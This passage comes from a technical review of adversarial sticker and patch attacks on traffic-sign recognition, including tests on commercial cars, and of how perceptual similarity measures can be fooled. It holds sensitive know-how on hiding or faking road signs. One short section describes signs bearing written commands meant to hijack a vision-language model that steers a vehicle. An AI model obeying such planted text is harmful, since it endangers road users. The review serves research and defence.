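Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the other 28 failed on all three. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that could recognise both kinds of sign. One used RP2 stickers computed against Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB stickers computed against YOLO v5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for black-box transfer in the original papers. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original test, but it failed on all four cars tested here.

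The successes matter despite the low average, because an attacker who can find out which cars are vulnerable doesn't need a method that works on all of them. RP2 hid a stop sign from a current production car on every run in these tests, although in the original paper it transferred to other detectors only 18.9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap between academic and commercial systems. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Those three kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps one for about three seconds at most.

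This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. Suppose that a hiding attack works in stretch j with probability h_j, and an attack that makes a false sign appear works there with probability a_j. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, while a false sign has to appear in only one:

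$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j\qquad\qquad P(\text{false sign})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

If each attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. A conventional average over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to measurements of printed stop signs taken outdoors at up to 30 metres. In these tests, the attacker knew the detector's internals.

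| Hiding method | Average over frames | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. If a system remembers the signs it detects, detecting the sign at close range is enough to defeat the attack.

The estimates in the last column are rough. They may be too low, because multiplying the probabilities treats the stretches as independent, and a pattern that works at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to work at 18. The result also depends heavily on how quickly a car stores a sign, and Wang and colleagues could only say that this takes at most a second. RP2's figures at 35 mph give a success rate of about 20% if it takes a full second, but practically zero if it takes a twentieth of a second. The 6.6%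 is an average over many such assumptions.

Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. They never fooled the only car without it, and the one car they did fool had it. The commercial models may differ too much from the public detectors used to compute the attacks. Maps are an unlikely explanation because the experimenters had put the signs up temporarily on a roof.

The slow driving may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so a car with memory had roughly five times as long to detect and store the sign. The sample is also small, with one model tested from each of four brands. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by those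 four brands and one other.

The tests covered only hiding attacks, so the best-known sticker attack, which turns Stop into Speed Limit 45, remains untested on these cars. If a car remembers the signs it has detected, the attack's success would depend on what the car does when a later reading contradicts an earlier one. If it keeps the first reading, the sticker has to work from far away, but if it replaces that reading with the later one, then for speed limits the last stretch before the sign matters most.

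False signs may be a bigger worry than hidden ones. In preliminary tests, Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a computed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. A car that remembers detected signs might be fooled by only a few such frames. Wang and colleagues estimate that SIB's version of this attack succeeds 64.2% of the time on detectors that the attacker hadn't used to compute the pattern, compared with 12.4% for SIB's hiding attack. They didn't test false signs on cars.

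### Are the usual test networks too easy to fool?

Many sticker papers still report results on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two small classifiers from the original RP2 experiments. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, checked whether these networks are typical. They trained both designs, a third traffic-sign network called CNN-STN, and five general-purpose networks on both the American and the German signs, then attacked all eight with a faint, graffiti-like pattern and a more visible one.

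In the digital tests, LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool and the general-purpose networks were mostly harder. MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both attacks, but ResNet18 and EfficientNet were more vulnerable. For the physical test, which covered only the three traffic-sign networks, Pavlitska and colleagues pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the targeted success rates, with the faint pattern first and the visible one second.

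| Network design | Trained on American signs | Trained on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% / 100% | 1.7% / 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% / 61.0% | 2.7% / 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

The training data seems to matter as much as the design. The faint pattern fooled LISA-CNN in every frame when the network was trained on American signs, but almost never when it was trained on German ones. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect this is because the American set is smaller. The American-trained version was fooled even though it classified 99.7% of clean American test images correctly.

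These targeted rates count only the misreadings the attacker intended, so a network that resisted the attack may still have misread the sign as something else. This may be why the results look more reassuring than those of MohajerAnsari and colleagues, who counted every error.

Even so, a high success rate on LISA-CNN is weak evidence about modern classifiers, and even weaker evidence about cars. This limitation applies to a recent claim about universal stickers, which an attacker could place in the same position on any sign. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) tried plain black or white rectangles in every position that would fit on all the signs, and kept the position where LISA-CNN's confidence in wrong answers was highest. They repeated the search for sticker widths and heights from 5% to 50% of the sign's size. In nearly every case, one or two stickers in the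 same position on every sign made the network misclassify all the signs, most often as a pedestrian crossing.

But "all the signs" were just three signs in Street View images, one Stop, one Yield and one Merge. Etim and Szefer chose the sticker position using the same three images they tested it on, so the result doesn't show that the position would work on other signs, or even on another photograph of the same stop sign. They added the stickers digitally and did not print any. The experiment does show that an attack on LISA-CNN needs little sophistication.

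### How much of the effect is plain occlusion?

A sticker can confuse a classifier just by covering enough of the sign, whatever is printed on it. Etim and Szefer's most effective black rectangle measured 40% by 50% of the sign's size, or about a fifth of the square around the sign, and LISA-CNN's average confidence in its wrong answers was over 80%. This confidence grew with the size of the black stickers, as one would expect if they worked by hiding the sign, but with white stickers it rose and then fell, and the best one reached only about 42%. So even with plain stickers, the effect doesn't depend only on how much of the sign is covered.

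An experiment needs plain stickers of the same size as a control to show what a computed pattern adds. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. An image-generating network produced their "naturalistic" patches, starting from a peacock, a dog or a bear, and a search adjusted the network's input until the picture lowered a detector's confidence in the Stop class.

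They pasted the signs from GTSRB onto backgrounds photographed by the camera of their test vehicle, a small research car called a QCar, because the dataset's close-up images don't look much like the view from a vehicle. They also matched the brightness and reproduced the distortion of the camera's lens. They trained one YOLOv5 detector on these images to compute the patches and a smaller one to run on the car. For the test, the car and the sign stood still for 15 seconds at a time while they recorded the detector's confidence in Stop. The table shows how much each kind of patch changed that confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three positions on the sign.

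| Patch size and distance | Clean sign | White square | Black square | Three computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.30 m | 0.78 | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.13 to −0.22 |
| Medium, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.34 |
| Large, 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Large, 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| Large, 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | about −0.01 |

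The small patches at 0.30 metres give the clearest evidence that the pattern matters, because plain squares of that size had almost no effect while the computed patches lowered confidence substantially. With large patches at the same distance, plain squares produced nearly three quarters of the average drop, so most of the effect was probably occlusion. Testing only large computed patches would therefore have overstated the pattern's effect. Further away, the computed patches lost their advantage, and at 0.60 metres the black square had a larger effect than any of them.

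Even the largest drop left an average confidence of about 0.42. That is above the 0.25 threshold that Eykholt and colleagues used for an earlier version of YOLO, so a detector with that setting would often still report the sign. D'Urso and colleagues measured confidence rather than missed signs, and their car was stationary. They also tested only one type of patch, which had to look natural, and this limited the patterns the search could use. An unrestricted pattern might do better when compared with the same plain squares.

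Neither experiment measured how often ordinary vandalism causes errors. Etim and Szefer searched for the most damaging position, which a vandal wouldn't do, so randomly placed stickers of the same size should cause fewer errors than theirs. But plain stickers can do some harm, and a driving system has to cope with them whether or not anyone is attacking it.

### Signs with misleading text

A sign can also mislead a machine with words. A vision-language model processes both pictures and text, and can read writing that appears in a picture. If such a model helped to steer a vehicle, an attacker could put up a sign with a written command and hope that the model followed it. A sticker attack instead uses a pattern that means nothing to people to make the classifier misread the sign. The written command works only if the model reads it correctly and then treats it as an instruction, so better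 sign recognition wouldn't prevent the attack and might even help it.

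## How do perceptual similarity measures work, and can they be fooled?

Pixel-by-pixel distances are a rather poor match for people's judgements of how alike two images look. Perceptual similarity measures based on neural networks do better, but most can be fooled by changes people can barely see, and the versions built to resist such attacks have their own weaknesses.

### Why pixel distances fall short

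Take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A sticker covers 48 of the 1,024 pixels and changes each by 0.8. In a second copy, faint noise changes every pixel by 0.031, which is about 8 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 distances from the original are

$$\sqrt{48\times 0.8^2}\approx 5.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{1024\times 0.031^2}\approx 1.0$$

| Measure | Sticker | Noise |
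|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 48 | 1,024 |
| L2 distance | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Largest change (L-infinity) | 0.8 | 0.031 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.0375 | 0.031 |

Only the sticker is obvious to a person, yet the mean changes are almost equal, and L0 is 21 times as large for the noise. L2 and L-infinity rank the two correctly here, but they ignore where the changed pixels are. If the same 48 changes were scattered across the image as specks, every number in the table would stay the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that L2 treats pixels as independent, and that blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but its L2 distance only a little.

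Small movements cause the opposite error, a large Lp distance between images that look alike. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) examined small colour photographs of a dog and a horse that another group had shifted or rotated to fool a classifier. People would still say each altered photograph looked similar to its original, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4.

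Sharif and colleagues then showed that it isn't sufficient either. They asked 399 people recruited online to label 25 small images each. For each type of distance, one group saw the original images and another saw adversarial examples computed to fool a neural network. A third group saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

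| Distance from the original | Images | Original | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | Colour photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | Colour photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. The sticker in the worked example covers 4.7%. An L0 limit loose enough to allow that sticker would therefore also allow edits that turn one digit into another.

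Digits are an easy case, because a few strokes can change which digit people see, and the photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits might stop an attacker from misleading people, but might also rule out many ordinary adversarial examples.

These studies tested whether people gave two images the same label. People would readily give a stickered stop sign and a clean one the same label, although nobody would mistake one for the other. A perceptual measure can be good at judging whether two images show the same thing but poor at judging whether they look the same, or the reverse.

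### SSIM and FSIM

SSIM, the Structural Similarity Index, compares two images window by window. In the form given by appliedAI, a German organisation that has tested perceptual measures on adversarial examples, the score for a pair of windows x and y is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here μ is a window's average brightness, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures contrast. σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

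The worked example shows what this averaging does to a sticker. Suppose the original image is a uniform dark grey with value 0.1, and the constants have their usual values for this scale, 0.0001 and 0.0009. Let the noise raise half the pixels in each window by 0.031 and lower the other half. The average brightness doesn't change, so the first fraction is 1. The original has no contrast, so the second fraction is

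$$\frac{0.0009}{0.031^2+0.0009}\approx 0.48$$

The noise therefore lowers the whole image's score to about 0.48. The sticker in this example is a block of 6 by 8 pixels near the middle, and the windows measure 8 by 8 pixels and move one pixel at a time. Of the 625 windows, 195 touch the sticker and score between 0 and about 0.08. The other 430 are unchanged and score 1, so the average is about 0.7. The faint noise therefore counts as the larger change under SSIM, although people would see the sticker as the larger change.

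Once the windows that touch the sticker score near zero, making the sticker darker or brighter barely changes the average score. If those windows are a share q of the total, the average stays near 1 − q, so it depends much more on the sticker's size than on how dark or bright it is.

The SSIM score also depends on the texture underneath the noise. If the original has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each window, the same noise gives a score of about 0.99. People also tend to notice noise more on plain surfaces, so the scores should differ, but SSIM exaggerates the difference when the plain surface is dark, like the red part of a stop sign.

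Sharif and colleagues found similar errors in real pictures. When they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the SSIM between the original and altered picture was 0.95. A noisy copy of the original scored only 0.87, although it still showed the same person. SSIM is also sensitive to movement, and the horse and its slightly transformed copy scored 0.36.

FSIM, the Feature Similarity Index, is designed to give more weight to the parts of an image that people notice. It compares two images' gradient and phase congruency at each point. The gradient measures how sharply the brightness changes. Phase congruency is high where patterns of different sizes line up, as they do at an edge or corner, and depends little on brightness or contrast. Points with high phase congruency count for more in the final average. A sticker's edges should therefore affect the score more than they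 do under SSIM, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, FSIM matched people's judgments only slightly more often than SSIM did.

### How LPIPS works

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, replaces these hand-designed features with the activations of a neural network. Zhang and colleagues built versions on three existing classifiers, AlexNet, VGG and the much smaller SqueezeNet. To compare images x and x₀, a program follows these steps:

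1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (channels) at each one.
2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the proportions between its channels matter.
3. Subtract the two lists at each position and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
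5. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0,hw})\big\|_2^2$$

where layer l has a grid of H_l by W_l positions, ŷ is the list of activations after scaling, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. Identical images have a distance of 0.

LPIPS learns its weights from people's judgments of similarity. Zhang and colleagues showed people an image patch and two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. LPIPS computes a distance for each copy, and a small extra network uses the two distances to predict the person's choice. Training adjusts the weights to improve that prediction and leaves the pretrained network unchanged. The VGG version has only 1,472 weights to learn. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network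 as well, its predictions were better for the kinds of distortion used in training but worse for the output of real image-processing programs.

Even without this calibration, the three networks agreed with human choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for L2, 63.1% for SSIM and 63.8% for FSIM. Guessing would score 50%. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time because many choices were close. If four out of five people prefer one copy, a measure that picks it scores 80%, but a randomly chosen person would score only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²). A measure that always picks the majority's choice could therefore score above 73.9%.

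Networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well as networks trained on classification, while networks with random weights did much worse. Zhang and colleagues concluded that features useful for understanding images also tend to be good for comparing them. That helps explain why LPIPS is accurate, but it also means LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial examples fool.

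LPIPS limits the effect of a small, strong change in a similar way to SSIM. After scaling, each list of activations has length 1. In these networks the activations are never negative, so the squared difference between two lists a and b is

$$\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos\theta\le 2$$

where θ is the angle between them. If all the weights were 1 and a sticker affected a share q of the positions in one layer, that layer would add at most 2q to the distance. Making the sticker more extreme could not push its contribution past that limit. The classifier studied by Xiang and colleagues had no such limit on the scores it averaged, so a few positions could outweigh all the others. A sticker can therefore change a classifier's answer while causing only a modest LPIPS distance. The limit is looser in deeper layers, where each position depends on a large part of the image and even a small sticker can affect most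 of the grid.

### What "similar" meant in the human data

Zhang and colleagues' BAPPS dataset contains about 484,000 human judgements of 64-by-64-pixel image patches. The researchers chose small patches so that people would concentrate on low-level appearance rather than on what the picture showed. The distortions included noise, blur, colour changes, small shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-processing networks. None of these was a sticker or another object covering part of a scene, so an LPIPS distance for a stickered sign measures a kind of change that LPIPS wasn't calibrated on.

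A measure trained on these choices also learns only which copy is closer, not how large a distance has to be before people notice the difference. To study that, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, in which people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that did well on one test generally did well on the other (correlation 0.928). But the second test used the same kinds of distortion, so it can't provide a threshold for stickers either.

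Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used a broader idea of similarity in *DreamSim*. They used an image generator to make about 20,000 sets of three pictures. Each set showed the same category of object, but the pictures differed in ways such as pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or number of items. People chose which of two pictures was more like the third, and the researchers kept only the sets on which people agreed.

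Their measure, DreamSim, combines the outputs of several large vision networks into a single list of numbers, E, for each image. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) gives the distance as

$$D(x,y)=1-\frac{E(x)\cdot E(y)}{\|E(x)\|\,\|E(y)\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. DreamSim predicted 96.16% of the choices in NIGHTS, Fu and colleagues' own collection. That figure isn't comparable with the roughly 69% for the networks on BAPPS, because NIGHTS leaves out the sets people disagreed on.

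DreamSim compares whole images rather than averaging differences over grid positions, so it won't necessarily dilute a sticker's effect as LPIPS does. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) notes that DreamSim penalises damage to prominent objects more than damage to the background, so a sticker in the middle of a sign might count for more than its area suggests. However, DreamSim was designed to respond to what a picture shows, so it might still rate a stickered stop sign as similar to a clean one because both show a stop sign.

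DreamSim is clearly better than pixel distance at measuring that kind of similarity. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people compared photographs with computer-generated versions of the same scene and said whether they were the same. Small DreamSim distances predicted when people would answer "same", but PSNR, a rescaled form of L2, did not.

Newer measures mostly improve on one kind of similarity at a time, so no single measure is strongest. BAPPS is still a standard test for low-level appearance, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses it for that purpose. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) introduces EDOKS, a measure that uses no deep network, and reports that it agrees with human choices on BAPPS better than other low-level measures and nearly as well as deep ones. *CLPIPS* (2026) retrains LPIPS on people's rankings for one task, on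 the grounds that general measures still fail to reproduce such judgements.

A more ambitious approach lets the user specify which kind of similarity matters. Zhang and colleagues had asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape counts. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) collected a million human judgements on about 25,000 sets of three images, each about an aspect described in words. Even the strongest vision-language models often disagreed with people, so the paper introduced a measure trained on these judgements. A stickered sign should score as very similar to a clean sign of the same type on "which road sign it shows", but much less similar on "the condition of its surface". A measure that gives one score for overall similarity has to mix the two.

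### Fooling the measures

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, attacked LPIPS in both directions. In one attack, they looked for an image that is close to a photograph by LPIPS but looks very different. They took a source photograph a and an unrelated target b, and searched for an image x that minimises

$$\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{\text{LPIPS}}(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

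They set ε, the limit on LPIPS distance, to the distance between the source and a slightly noisy copy of it. Across 30 photographs, the VGG version of LPIPS let x move an average of 16.2 times as far from the source as the noisy copy, measured in relative L2, and some of the results looked nothing like the source. An attacker could therefore make a large visible change while keeping LPIPS as low as it is for a little noise.

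The opposite attack kept the L2 change small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The final LPIPS distance between a photograph and its altered copy averaged 3.12 times the typical distance between two different photographs in the set, even though people could hardly see the change.

E-LPIPS makes both attacks harder by averaging LPIPS over many random transformations T, applied in the same way to both images:

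$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb E_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

The transformations shift, flip, darken and shrink the images and swap their colour channels. Kettunen and colleagues also made small changes to the network, such as randomly switching off 1% of its activations and including every convolutional layer. To fool this version of LPIPS, a change has to work under all these conditions, much as a sticker has to work from many viewpoints. The attacker knew about the random transformations and averaged over them with EOT, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle.

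These defences reduced the distance the first attack moved the image from 16.3 to 3.0 times the reference distance, and each contributed. The changes to the layers lowered the figure to 14.5, shifts and flips then lowered it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, different scales to 4.6, and randomly switching off activations to 3.0. E-LPIPS still agreed with human choices on BAPPS 69.16% of the time, about as often as ordinary LPIPS.

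In the opposite attack, though, a small L2 change could still raise the E-LPIPS distance to 0.63 times the typical distance between different photographs. Kettunen and colleagues note that the change was more visible than with LPIPS, but a threshold on E-LPIPS would still have to tolerate quite large errors.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested more measures, using a simpler standard of success. They took 12,227 BAPPS examples on which all the human raters agreed about which of two copies was closer to the original. They tried to alter the closer copy so that the measure ranked it as farther. One attack could change every pixel by up to about 4 levels out of 255, and another could change a single pixel by any amount. The table shows how often each attack reversed a correct ranking.

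| Measure | Faint change to the whole patch | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

DISTS is another measure based on network features, designed to tolerate small differences in texture and position. It did well against faint changes but badly against a single altered pixel, so a measure that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. SSIM did best against the one-pixel attack, partly because a single pixel affects only a few of the windows it compares.

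The one-pixel attack is the closest of these to a sticker, and it requires only the measure's scores, not knowledge of its internals. LPIPS's poor result is consistent with the limit on what a small area can contribute, because the patches were only 64 by 64 pixels. AlexNet's last layers reduce such a patch to a grid of 3 by 3 positions, so one pixel can affect most of the grid. Reversing a ranking may also take only a small change in distance. The result shows that LPIPS can be unreliable for small local changes, but not that one pixel would have the same effect on a full-size photograph.

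Attacks designed for one measure can also work on others. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered patches that fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS, mostly by bending the image very slightly, and then strengthened them with faint changes to the pixels. In the strongest test on other measures, the patches reversed 43% of the correct rankings made by LPIPS with VGG and 33% of those made by E-LPIPS.

L2, the crudest measure, lost only 12% of its correct rankings. It had fewer to begin with, but it still ranked 68% of the patches correctly after the attack, compared with 60% for E-LPIPS and 49% for LPIPS with VGG, which are both much better than L2 when there is no attacker. The test put measures related to LPIPS at a disadvantage, because Ghildyal and Liu had kept only patches that fooled LPIPS. The best result, 79%, came from a version of LPIPS that they had redesigned to tolerate small shifts.

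An attack on a classifier can also distort a perceptual measure it didn't target. appliedAI computed adversarial examples against VGG classifiers, then measured their LPIPS distances from the original photographs. As a control, it added each attack's changes to other photographs, where they looked much the same but didn't fool the classifier. When LPIPS also used VGG, the adversarial examples generally had larger distances than the controls. When LPIPS used AlexNet or SqueezeNet, the difference nearly disappeared for the standard attack, but not for attacks that limit how much brightness moves around the image. An LPIPS distance can therefore partly reflect the attack's effect on the network rather than what people see. Using a different network in LPIPS from the one attacked reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it.

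### Hardened measures

One response is to train the measure on attacked images. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) trained LPIPS's weights as usual, except that each step began by altering one of the distorted copies to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The weights were then adjusted to predict the human choice despite the alteration.

R-LPIPS resisted attacks better than LPIPS but was still vulnerable. On distortions produced by neural networks, an attack that changed one copy by up to 8 levels per pixel reduced LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 68.4%, and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 74.8%. The improvement was smaller for pictures enlarged by software, where LPIPS scored 58.5% and R-LPIPS 61.4% under the same attack. Without an attack, R-LPIPS scored nearly 4 points lower than LPIPS on ordinary noise, blur and similar distortions.

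R-LPIPS did better in a test of absolute distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues altered photographs by at most 0.05 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1, to make the distance as large as possible. LPIPS rose above 0.5 for nearly all of them, a level that earlier work had associated with visible differences. R-LPIPS stayed well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted it.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, made the underlying network more robust instead. They started with CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. During further training, an attack made faint changes to each picture, and the network learned to keep its output close to its original output for the clean picture. The table shows how often the measures agreed with people, first on clean images and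 then under an attack that changed each pixel by up to 4 levels.

| Network | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardened DINO | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| Hardened CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |

Hardening usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat, but here it increased accuracy. After further training on NIGHTS, hardened CLIP came close to DreamSim's accuracy while remaining much more resistant to attack. It is probably a better choice than DreamSim or ordinary LPIPS when a measure has to work against an attacker. But on BAPPS, where people compared low-level appearance, an attacker could still make the hardened measures give the wrong answer more than three quarters of the time, which is worse than guessing.

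A proof can give firmer protection than training. *LipSim* (2023) uses a network with a guarantee that moving an image by an L2 distance r moves its features by at most r. Suppose that one copy is closer to a reference image than another by a margin g in such a feature space. Changing the reference by r can alter each of the two distances by at most r, so the ranking can't reverse if

$$2r<g$$

This holds for every possible attack of that size. According to Croce and colleagues, the guarantee comes with a considerable loss of agreement with people on clean images.

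The protection covers only changes with a small L2 distance, and stickers usually have a large one. Croce and colleagues tested their networks against L2 changes of up to 3. A sticker that covers 4.7% of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and changes each colour value it covers by 0.8 has an L2 distance of about 67. R-LPIPS and the hardened versions of CLIP and DINO were likewise trained on faint changes spread over the whole image. None of these tests shows how a hardened measure would respond to a printed patch designed to fool both the classifier and the measure.

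## What do perceptual measures show about stickers?

Perceptual measures estimate how much a stickered picture differs from the clean original. They are a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the sticker, and an even worse guide to whether anyone would worry about it. In one test on traffic signs, an undisguised square patch got a better SSIM score than a patch designed to blend in.

Researchers use these measures in three ways. Some penalize visible changes with one while searching for a pattern. Others score the finished pattern and report the result as evidence that it is well hidden. Scores can also be used to compare attacks as different as stickers, shadows and faint noise. The first use requires the least accuracy, because even a rough penalty may steer the search towards a less visible pattern, whereas the other two rely on the score itself being right.

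### Unlike, noticeable or suspicious

A stickered sign can look different from the clean sign, be noticeable, or look suspicious. SSIM and LPIPS compare two images, so at best they measure how different the two look. A driver sees only one sign, for a second or two, with nothing to compare it to. Whether the driver notices a sticker depends on attention and on how much the sticker stands out from the rest of the sign, and whether it looks suspicious depends on what the driver thinks it is.

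RP2's graffiti-shaped stickers are plainly visible and make a stop sign look very different from a clean one, but most people would take them for vandalism. A small square of computed, multicoloured speckle might change much less of the sign and still look odder. Moving the camera a few centimetres can change nearly every pixel without anyone noticing. Papers on attacks often use "stealthy" to mean that a change is small, hard to notice or unlikely to raise suspicion, so the meaning of a result depends on what the researchers measured or asked.

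### Penalties on visible changes

PS-GAN, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early attack that built appearance into the design of a sticker. *The Outline of Deception* describes it as a generative adversarial network whose patches resemble the graffiti on real signs. In such a network, a generator learns to produce patches that mislead the classifier, while a discriminator learns to tell those patches from real pictures. The generator is penalized whenever the discriminator succeeds. This penalty comes from a trained network instead of a formula like SSIM, and it favors patches that look like real stickers, even if the stickered sign looks different from a clean one. The patches are therefore meant to avoid suspicion even though people will notice them.

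*The Outline of Deception* argues that such a patch may look natural on its own but out of place on a traffic sign, and that it tends to cover the sign's main symbol. Dutta and Zhang write that PS-GAN's patches are still highly conspicuous at the settings where the attack works best.

The alternative in *The Outline of Deception*, called TSEP-Attack, confines the change to a narrow ring along the sign's edge and leaves the number or symbol in the middle uncovered. A generator network fills the ring with a pattern, and training minimises

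$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{colour}}+g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2L_{\text{texture}},\qquad g(\Delta E)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(12-\Delta E)}}$$

L_adv is the classifier's raw score for the true class, averaged over random changes in angle, size and lighting. ΔE is the difference between the average colours of the ring and the background it has to match, measured in LAB, which EOT also uses. The colour penalty applies only when ΔE is above 12. The factor g is close to zero when ΔE is 14 and close to one when it is 10, so the texture penalty takes effect only once the colours roughly match.

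A threshold of 12 is generous. On the scale the paper quotes, differences between 10 and 49 are clearly noticeable, so the colour penalty can reach zero while the ring is still visibly the wrong colour. The colour penalty also compares averages, so a ring that is too light on one side and too dark on the other could have a ΔE of zero, although the texture penalty would catch some of that.

Dutta and Zhang designed the penalty in their attack, IAP, around a known weakness of human eyesight. People are less likely to notice a change where a picture is already busy, so the penalty makes changes cheaper there:

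$$D(x,x')=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{k,l}\frac{|x_{kl}-x'_{kl}|}{\sigma_{kl}+\lambda}$$

The sum runs over the h by w pixels of the patch. σ is high where neighbouring pixels vary a lot, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same change therefore adds more to the sum on a plain wall than in a hedge. IAP also adjusts a pixel's red, green and blue values together, to keep its basic colour. This rule accounted for most of the concealment. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with a standard method, the attack worked slightly more often but the patches became much easier to see. Such a patch would probably be hard to hide on a road sign, since most of the sign's surface is flat colour.

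A penalty can also keep a particular feature out of an image. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-to-image model to generate posters that a detector mistakes for road signs. Its method, DiffSign, uses CLIP to compare each poster with a short description, such as one that mentions a painted ghost, and penalises a poor match. Without this penalty, the posters still fooled the detector in 88.6% of simulated stop-sign scenes, but they often contained the word STOP, which would reveal the attack to people.

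### Why an obvious patch can score best

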